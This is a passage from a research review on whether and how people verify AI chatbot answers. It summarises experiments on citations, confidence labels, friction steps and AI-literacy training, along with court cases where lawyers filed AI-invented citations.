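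Feeling slightly familiar with a topic may be worse than not feeling familiar with it at all. Yazan's participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7 on average. Those who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it, although they didn't check significantly less. Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "large language model", did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't check significantly more. They may have been better at judging what they read.

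In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for a right or a wrong answer. Those with a higher need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, were better at resisting persuasion, while self-reported expertise made no clear difference. The researchers barred outside sources, so this is evidence about who resists persuasion, not who checks.

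*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire about whether people verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and reflect on its effects. People with a high need for cognition tended to score higher on it. In one study, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of which were false. Questionnaire scores explained only 2% of the variation in how much people said they had verified the statements, and 6% of the variation in how accurately they judged them. A person's general attitude to checking is therefore a weak predictor of what they will do in a particular task.

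There is less evidence on time pressure. One of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said they would probably skip the sources if in a rush. In the survey, people were on average neutral about whether checking takes too much time. Their most common reasons for checking were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to get them right before sharing them (52.2%), while 38.9% mentioned high stakes.

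### Lawyers who didn't check

Lawyers have all these reasons to check, and a professional duty to do so, yet some have filed documents citing court cases that an AI invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal scholar Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases worldwide by 17 May 2026. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which a legal technology company compiles partly from Charlotin's data, lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

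In one Indiana case, a lawyer cited three invented cases in three separate briefs. According to Charlotin, the lawyer admitted trusting the citations because they looked credible, and the court imposed a $6,000 penalty. Cronkite News (2025) reports that a judge in Arizona found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in an appeal over Social Security benefits were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Looking up an invented case in a legal database would normally show that it doesn't exist, so these errors came from skipping an available check that would probably have caught them.

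In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyers stood by their citations even after the court and the other side questioned them. They submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training. One US state has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

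These cases show that lawyers sometimes fail to check AI output despite a professional duty to do so. They don't show how often this happens, because the database leaves out lawyers who find an invented case and delete it. The number of cases could be rising because lawyers use AI more, or because judges and opponents look harder for mistakes, even if each lawyer checks as carefully as before. Court decisions also rarely compare confident and cautious AI answers, so they can't show that an assistant's tone caused the mistakes.

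### Does checking help?

In Yazan's experiment, people who visited more AI sources besides the chatbot answered more questions correctly. The number of ordinary web pages they visited made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that checking one AI with another could be useful, but their further analysis gives reasons to doubt this.

The study compared people with each other, then compared each person's answers across the six questions. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more of them than usual. People who consult several AI tools may therefore just be better at this kind of task. The link was also clearer when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when people most need a check, visiting other AI sources didn't significantly improve accuracy.

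The lack of a link for ordinary web pages is also hard to interpret, because people tend to check what they find difficult. In an invented example, suppose someone answers ten easy questions and ten hard ones. Without checking, they would get nine of the easy ones and three of the hard ones right. They check only the hard ones, which raises their score on those to six. They are then right on 60% of the questions they checked and 90% of the questions they didn't, so checking looks harmful even though it doubled their score on the hard questions.

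Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who checks. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They asked 3,006 people to judge popular news articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged some of them, chosen at random, to search the web. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to believe an article that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading.

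In another experiment, Aslett and colleagues had 1,054 people judge an article, search the web and judge it again. Of those who had at first correctly judged the article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their minds and called it true. Only 5.8% of those who had at first believed it later called it false or misleading. No group judged an article twice without searching, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway, but the result fits the randomised experiment.

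The researchers attribute the effect to poor search results. When a false story is new, a search may find mainly unreliable websites that repeat it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned such sites. However, searching also raised belief by 6.6 points when people judged articles three to six months after publication, so the newness of a story can't be the whole explanation. The experiments ran between 2019 and 2021 and tested news articles, not chatbot answers.

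### When checking corrects mistakes

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, found that searching helped people judge AI answers. They randomly divided 560 Americans into three groups. One saw only AI answers to general questions, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search for each question. Everyone rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were right, three contained a minor error and three a major one.

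| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with a minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with a major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results made people more doubtful of wrong answers, and searching for themselves also made people surer of right ones. The gap in confidence between right answers and answers with a minor error more than doubled, from 0.32 points without search results to 0.74 with people's own searches. But people still rated answers with a minor error above the midpoint of the scale, so they probably missed many of these errors even after checking. A higher need for cognition helped people only with major errors, although it made them more confident throughout.

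In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people also rated misleading videos as less credible after searching the web, but the average rating fell only from 2.2 to 1.9.

Searching helped in these experiments but did harm in the experiments on news, most likely because the quality of what people found differed. In Nahar's experiment, about nine in ten of the search results the researchers examined contained a correct answer. A patient who checks ibuprofen and sertraline on the NHS page is in a similar position to Nahar's participants, while someone who looks up an hour-old rumour is closer to Aslett's.

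### When sources share a mistake

The questions in Yazan's study were unusually hard to check. The researchers chose questions on which websites gave conflicting answers and which chatbots often got wrong. For the chatbot's wrong answers, they selected the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who looked up a wrong answer had a good chance of finding a website that gave the same answer. This could explain why ordinary web pages didn't help, and it means the result may not apply to questions on which reliable websites give the same answer.

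A second AI might repeat the first one's mistake or make a different one from the same muddled sources. Bottlenose dolphins recognised themselves in a mirror in a 2001 study, and Asian elephants did so in a more famous 2006 study. Several websites list the elephants as first, which leads chatbots to do the same. AI search summaries sometimes name magpies, which passed the test in a 2008 study.

People may not consider whether their sources are independent. When Yazan's participants explained how they had chosen an answer, they most often mentioned agreement between sources. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, 12 of the 22 participants trusted the AI more when its verdict matched their own checks. Relying on agreement is sensible if the sources are independent, but agreement between sources that copy one another adds little evidence. For the mirror question, comparing the dates of the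 original studies would be a better check than counting how many websites and chatbots say "elephants".

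## Which ways of showing sources and reliability help people check?

Links, quoted passages and confidence labels can all change how people check AI answers. The aim is selective checking, not just more checking.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Users check 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Each check takes two minutes, and checking a wrong answer corrects it 80% of the time. One new design raises the checking rate to 40% for all answers, and another raises it to 40% for wrong answers only.

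| | Original design | More checks on all answers | More checks on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers checked | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right answers checked | 16 of 80 | 32 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Time spent checking | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Errors corrected | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Selective checking | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

Each new design leads to 3.2 more corrected errors, but the first takes 12.5 extra minutes per additional correction and the second takes 2.5. The gap widens as assistants make fewer errors. If only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the first design takes 50 extra minutes per additional correction, while the second still takes 2.5.

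Checking every answer more can still be worthwhile when mistakes are serious, since most patients would spend 50 minutes to avoid a bleed. A display can also help by making each check quicker or more likely to reveal a mistake, even if people check the same answers.

### When a link replaces a check

People may see a link, assume that the page supports the answer, and move on without opening it.

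In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines for adults. People trusted answers with reference links more, and invented or broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was significant for only three of the nine topics.

The researchers recorded more clicks and more time spent on the results among people who saw links than among people who saw the same answers without links. But the second group had no reference links to click, so some increase was almost inevitable. If many people had opened the invalid links and noticed the problem, trust in those answers should have fallen.

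In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, and others saw citations picked at random from the ones for other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did.

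People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which seems to contradict Li and Aral's result. But the citations appeared as bare numbers, and people saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other answers, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. The difference in trust must have come from the few answers whose citations people inspected, or from differences between the groups. When people inspected a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers with no citation (7.73). Even these people had seen only an address, which is a much weaker check than reading the page.

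A reputable source may reassure people even more. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that highly credible sources made people less likely to verify an answer, and that cues to verify didn't make them more likely to. The study was a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once and usually asks people what they would choose, so it probably didn't observe whether people actually checked. Checking less when the source is good makes sense if the assistant has reported the source correctly. But if an assistant cites the NHS page on ibuprofen and still says the drug is safe to take with sertraline, the NHS's reputation makes the mistake harder to suspect.

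### Links, explanations and contradictions

Links can also help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and the researchers logged clicks.

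| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Clicked a source when the AI was right | Clicked a source when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | – | – |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | – | – |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 28% | 28% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 25% | 22% |

The wrong answers were often the more believable ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

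People clicked sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many people did the same thing every time. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked on all four questions that had sources. Still, some people made good use of what they found. Adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.

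When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Those who clicked still usually answered incorrectly, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They may have had trouble finding the relevant sentence.

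Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. With these figures, adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Most assistants probably exceed that on everyday questions, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would keep the explanation, even though people would correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

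Explanations may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people used an AI to help them judge whether claims were true, and could easily inspect the evidence behind its verdict. They used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. In the experiment with Theta, people who had an explanation clicked sources slightly less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

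Some wrong answers have explanations that contradict themselves. One of Theta's said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. They didn't click sources more often when the explanation contradicted itself, so they seem to have rejected the answer without checking it. Only three questions had such contradictions, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight contradictions automatically. This wouldn't help with the ibuprofen answer, which is wrong but doesn't contradict itself.

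### Making each check quicker

A reader given a link to a long document still has to find the relevant passage. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 people who review academic papers. Of these, 128 said they struggled to find the exact passage that supported a claim, and 82 had trouble getting access to the cited paper. When asked what would help, 72 wanted assistance finding the passage, and only 5 wanted to see an AI's confidence that a citation was correct. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* liked seeing excerpts from a source because these made checking easier.

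Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well excerpts work. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the AI's answer, and the last could open an explanation written by a language model.

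| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

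The calculated rows follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they made very different errors. People who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, while the other two groups rejected most of them. Explanations saved time per answer but not per error caught. If every judgment took the average time shown, catching an error would take about 3.5 minutes with explanations or full articles and about 2.3 minutes with paragraphs.

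The paragraphs made checking easier, which lowers c in the earlier formula for the value of a check, without reducing the chance that a check would catch a mistake (d). The explanations lowered both c and d. People in all three groups felt about equally sure of their judgments, so those with explanations had little sense that they were missing more errors.

This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes gave reasons against a wrong one anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so participants had reason to expect a fair assessment. A model that actually checked for mistakes might help more.

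The software chose the paragraphs by matching words in the AI's answer, so it could miss one that contradicted the answer in different words. On questions that required a list or a summary, people were somewhat less accurate with paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference was not significant.

Irons and colleagues measured how well checks work once people make them. They left out articles for which people had opened too little of the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly, so the experiment also can't show whether excerpts make people check more often.

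There is older evidence that easier checking can reduce overreliance. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves or accepting the answer. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested a way out. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a wrong suggestion much easier to spot.

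Readers can spot a mistake in a written explanation of an article only by comparing it with the article, whereas anyone can see where a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall. The explanations in the 2026 experiment didn't make mistakes easy to see, even though they were easy to read.

### Where assistants show their sources

Showing sources has only recently become common among AI assistants. When Kim and colleagues collected answers to their factual questions in the summer of 2024, none of ChatGPT's answers included a source, even with web browsing allowed. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave 5 to 10 sources. A year later, Ouyang and Narechania recorded how nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, displayed their references.

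| Feature in July 2025 | Assistants that had it |
|---|---|
| References within the text of the answer | 9 of 9 |
| Clickable web addresses | 8 of 9 |
| More detail when the user hovers over a reference | 7 of 9 |
| References in a sidebar | 6 of 9 |
| References at the foot of the answer | 5 of 9 |

Companies change these features often, so some of these assistants have probably changed since. The categories also don't distinguish previews that quote the supporting sentence from those that give only the page's title, although that difference may matter more than where the preview appears.

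The number of references is a poor guide to how well an answer is supported. Claude gave 10 every time, while DeepSeek averaged about two. A user who treats a long list as strong evidence would trust Claude's answers more, even where the evidence is weak.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of displaying sources with 372 people who used an AI to research an essay on a policy question. The sources appeared in a list that people had to open, in a list always visible below the answer, in a card that popped up when they hovered over a citation, or in a sidebar lined up with the text. The pop-up cards made it easy to look at a source while working. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking than essays written with the other layouts.

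The researchers observed people using sources by logging their clicks and hovers. But participants had to cite at least four sources in the essay and had watched a video on how to use the display. Many may have opened a page to find something to cite rather than to test the AI's answer. The results are better evidence about which layout suits careful work than about which would get a patient in a hurry to check it.

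### Labels and reminders

Links give people something to check, and reliability labels can suggest which answers need checking. The screenshot experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* tested confidence labels, percentages and source icons on both right and wrong chatbot answers. One wrong answer gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

People rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, 3.78 against 3.63 out of 5. This gap was no larger than the one between answers labelled high-confidence and low-confidence. The researchers assigned these labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so a wrong answer labelled high-confidence would look about as accurate as a right one labelled low-confidence. Labels could therefore help people choose what to check if they were reliable, but could mislead them just as easily if they weren't.

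Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Users who never find out whether an answer is right could keep their first impression for longer. Participants couldn't open any of the sources, so the researchers didn't observe any checking.

When Li and Aral highlighted uncertain text, people trusted the answers less, but they also clicked less and spent less time on them than people who saw plain answers. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, coloured figures led people to ask more follow-up questions when the AI was wrong. The colours showed people which figures to ask about again. A highlighted sentence about gun control may give people a reason to dismiss the answer without giving them an easy way to check it.

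Source labels combined with a reminder to verify may increase people's intention to check AI answers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed screenshots of two AI answers to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw versions that also included labels such as "authoritative source A" and a note recommending that they check authoritative sources and consult professionals when appropriate. That half scored 4.72 out of 7 on intention to verify, compared with 4.41 for the other half.

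This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a change in behaviour. Participants rated whether they would consult authoritative sources and professionals, which those who saw the note had just been told to do. People who saw the note were no less willing to follow the AI's advice. The closest thing to a check was opening a small panel labelled "source information". Of the people who saw the note, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The panel contained only brief, neutral information, and nobody had the chance to consult a real source. The researchers also didn't compare right and wrong answers, so the trial can't show whether the note made checking more selective.

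### A button that checks the answer

In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* experiment, 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and got false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People who saw a more conversational version of the assistant trusted it more. The researchers also gave some people no way to verify the answer, and gave others a small warning icon, an optional verification button or a button they had to press before continuing.

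*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people given an optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button; the warning icon alone didn't lower it. People who pressed the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference between them and those who didn't.

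This experiment did record people checking answers, but checking was easy because they could press a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, without having to find or read a source. A similar button in a real assistant would be no better than asking "are you sure?" if it only had the same model assess its own answer.

Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether people would press the button more often for wrong answers than for right ones. If 2 answers in 100 were wrong and people pressed the button equally often for right and wrong answers, 49 of every 50 presses would confirm a right answer. That might be a minor inconvenience if each press took a few seconds, but people who saw so many confirmations might stop pressing the button before it revealed a mistake.

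## Can extra steps or training make people check?

A link or label can't help users who ignore it, so some researchers have tried to change how users behave, either by adding a step before they can accept an answer or by teaching them how AI makes mistakes.

Cognitive forcing is a term from medicine for steps, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested swaps and picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its advice and reasons appeared at once. In the cognitive forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button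 to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

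When the AI was wrong, the extra steps more than tripled the share of right choices, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. The three kinds of step did not differ significantly. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up an ingredient, so this is evidence that people thought harder, but it doesn't show whether they consulted another source.

The extra steps made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. Judging by the averages, people who had to take them chose the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right (about 67% of the time instead of 72%), but the figures are too imprecise to confirm such a small loss. If the loss is real, the extra steps would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than about 79% of the time.

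Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but only the difference in rated complexity was significant between groups. Comparing individuals gives stronger evidence that preference and performance conflict, since people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefit also varied by person and task. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking found the best possible swap 11% of the time with an extra step and 2% without one. Other people found it 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the easier task of choosing the right ingredient, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points.

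### Thinking first takes time

Working alone before consulting a chatbot can backfire when people are in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability, and most could also ask a chatbot about them. The researchers varied when the chatbot was available.

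With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it for the first third of the time scored 3.8 on average, compared with 2.75 for people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who had begun alone tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it, even with plenty of time.

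Someone who remembers a document is better able to notice when a chatbot misreports it. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers never saw their chatbot misreport a document in trials. They also barred other tools, so nobody could search the web.

Some extra steps mainly make people work to get past them. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys with both hands. Another hid the reply again after 15 seconds, and a third asked users to draft their own response first. All six increased the time and effort people spent, and also made them feel that the text was more their own. People changed how they worked to fit the restrictions. While developing a version that required prompts of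 at least 20 words, Chen and Gero had to block repeated sentences because people could easily use them to pad their prompts.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much a burden. The right amount depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait on every question comes to two minutes of waiting for each wrong answer. If the wait raises the share of right choices on the questions the AI gets wrong by 19 percentage points, people wait about 10 minutes for each mistake they avoid. With an assistant that is wrong twice in 100 answers, they would wait more than two hours for the same benefit.

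### Questions about the answer

A prompt can instead ask users to question what the AI has produced. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, and some did both. The rest got no questions.

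People asked to examine a plan's assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people asked to consider changes to it. But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question reduces overreliance. Asking both kinds did no better, although people rated the combination as more helpful than either kind alone.

The results for overall accuracy also conflict. People who examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures. But after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues estimated that this group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who got no questions.

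Interviews with another 12 people were more promising. The questions often prompted them to go back to the original material, such as the product reviews, even when they had barely looked at it before. This is independent verification, but the source was already on the screen, and a researcher was interviewing them as they worked.

Other prompts supply the doubts for the user. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people used an AI to draw up shortlists, and some saw AI-written criticisms of its suggestions. The criticisms led people to reflect on their choices, but the evidence is what they said, not a measured drop in errors. A criticism also doesn't replace another source. "What if you take other medicines?" could prompt the patient to read the ibuprofen leaflet, but it doesn't give them the information in the leaflet.

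People may also stop noticing such prompts. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI that played devil's advocate in group discussions. One participant felt that they "kind of tended to ignore it" more as the discussion went on. This is only one person's remark, but it is an example of habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated.

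### Showing answers that disagree

An assistant could answer the same question several times and show users where its answers differ. This would interrupt them less often when the answer is right, if the assistant repeats right answers more reliably than wrong ones.

In an invented example, an assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and then answers each question again. It repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so it changes 4 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Someone who checks only the questions where the answer changed will check 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. But they will see the other 12 wrong answers twice, which may make those answers more convincing.

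In a 2024 experiment, 252 people said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from a single passage, or from several that agreed, 54 switched. When two of three passages agreed and the third did not, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer.

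Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when to follow it. Among people whose first answer differed from the majority answer, 71% switched to the majority answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Conflicting answers improved people's understanding of the text when they read two passages, but not when they read three. Nobody could search for more information, so the experiment can't show whether disagreement would have led them to check another source.

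Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI programs that were each right 70% of the time. Small panels made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on advisers that mostly agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement left people confused.

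Splitting a single AI's advice into parts can also change how much people accept without making them more selective. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw advice based on more than one kind of data, either combined or in separate parts, with or without explanations. In designs where people followed correct advice 10 percentage points more often, they also rejected wrong advice about 9 points less often.

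### Teaching people how AI goes wrong

A short lesson about AI does not necessarily help people reject its mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave randomly chosen high-school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. Students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the lesson did not reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary page of the same title, the lesson made students reject more of the right suggestions.

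Lessons about AI often change what people say about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and later rated their knowledge of AI higher than a comparison group of 133 did. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the first group and by 0.37 points in the comparison group, whose activity also covered AI's limits.

In another trial, people who saw a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions became less willing to ask it risky ones, but were as willing as other people to ask low-risk ones. The trial measured what people intended to ask, not whether they checked the answers.

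Telling people what AI is may have a small effect on their behaviour. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people watched a short video about language models before answering questions with an AI's help. The videos made little difference to how much people relied on the AI overall. Those who saw a video presenting the models as machines relied on inconsistent answers about 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

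Longer training doesn't make people immune to AI mistakes either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for some doctors and no errors for others. About 70% consulted it, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors were in Pakistan and took part in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether doctors without it would have done worse.

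Practice may work better than a lesson alone. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised judging replies and improving their questions. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each one. Half the prompts left out important information.

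Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for other pupils. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the others (74% and 79%). After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct.

These are recorded actions, not just stated caution, and the pupils became more careful mainly where they needed to. But the researchers assigned whole classes by school timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The pupils also asked the same chatbot their follow-up questions. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking against outside sources from both the workshop and the test.

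Training with real failures made operators check more for the kind of failure they had experienced, but there is little similar evidence for chatbot users. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot. Researchers could test this more fully by letting some students discover the chatbot's mistakes for themselves, then logging which sources the students opened in later weeks.

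### After the first session

None of these experiments measured the effect of an extra step, a questioning prompt or a set of disagreeing answers beyond one session. Researchers have tracked the French workshop's effects for only two days. The meal experiment took people about 15 minutes on average, too short to show how they would respond to the same interruption after a month.

An extra step may well lose its effect with repetition, as people learn that it usually comes before a right answer. If the step appeared only before doubtful answers, people would learn that it usually comes before a wrong one, but the assistant would have to be able to identify those answers. Training can fail because people forget a lesson or don't apply it to a new subject.

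### Who would choose a slower assistant?

A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot has little obvious reason to slow it down. Users would notice the delay on every question but seldom see the mistakes it prevented, and they could switch to a faster assistant. The experiments probably understate this problem, because participants had to use the design the researchers gave them. Choosing designs by user ratings might also favour the wrong ones, since in the meal experiment the people who liked the system most did worse when the AI was wrong.

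The commercial cost may still be smaller than companies fear. In that experiment, adding an extra step made people only slightly less willing to use the AI often. Some companies already sell tools that show several answers, such as TeamAI, which Tsuchiya and Baba mention. It sends one prompt to several models and displays their replies side by side. Customers may want this for creative writing or coding, where different versions are useful even if none contains a mistake.

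Organisations that are held responsible for mistakes have a stronger reason to accept delays. A law firm could require its staff to open every case an AI cites before they file a document, because a few minutes per case is a small burden compared with a court penalty. A hospital could require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Both can choose the tools their staff use at work, although staff in a hurry might still use a chatbot on their phones.

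A consumer assistant could limit the delay to questions where a mistake is dangerous. For example, software can detect that the ibuprofen question concerns two medicines and prompt the patient to open the leaflet before it shows an answer.
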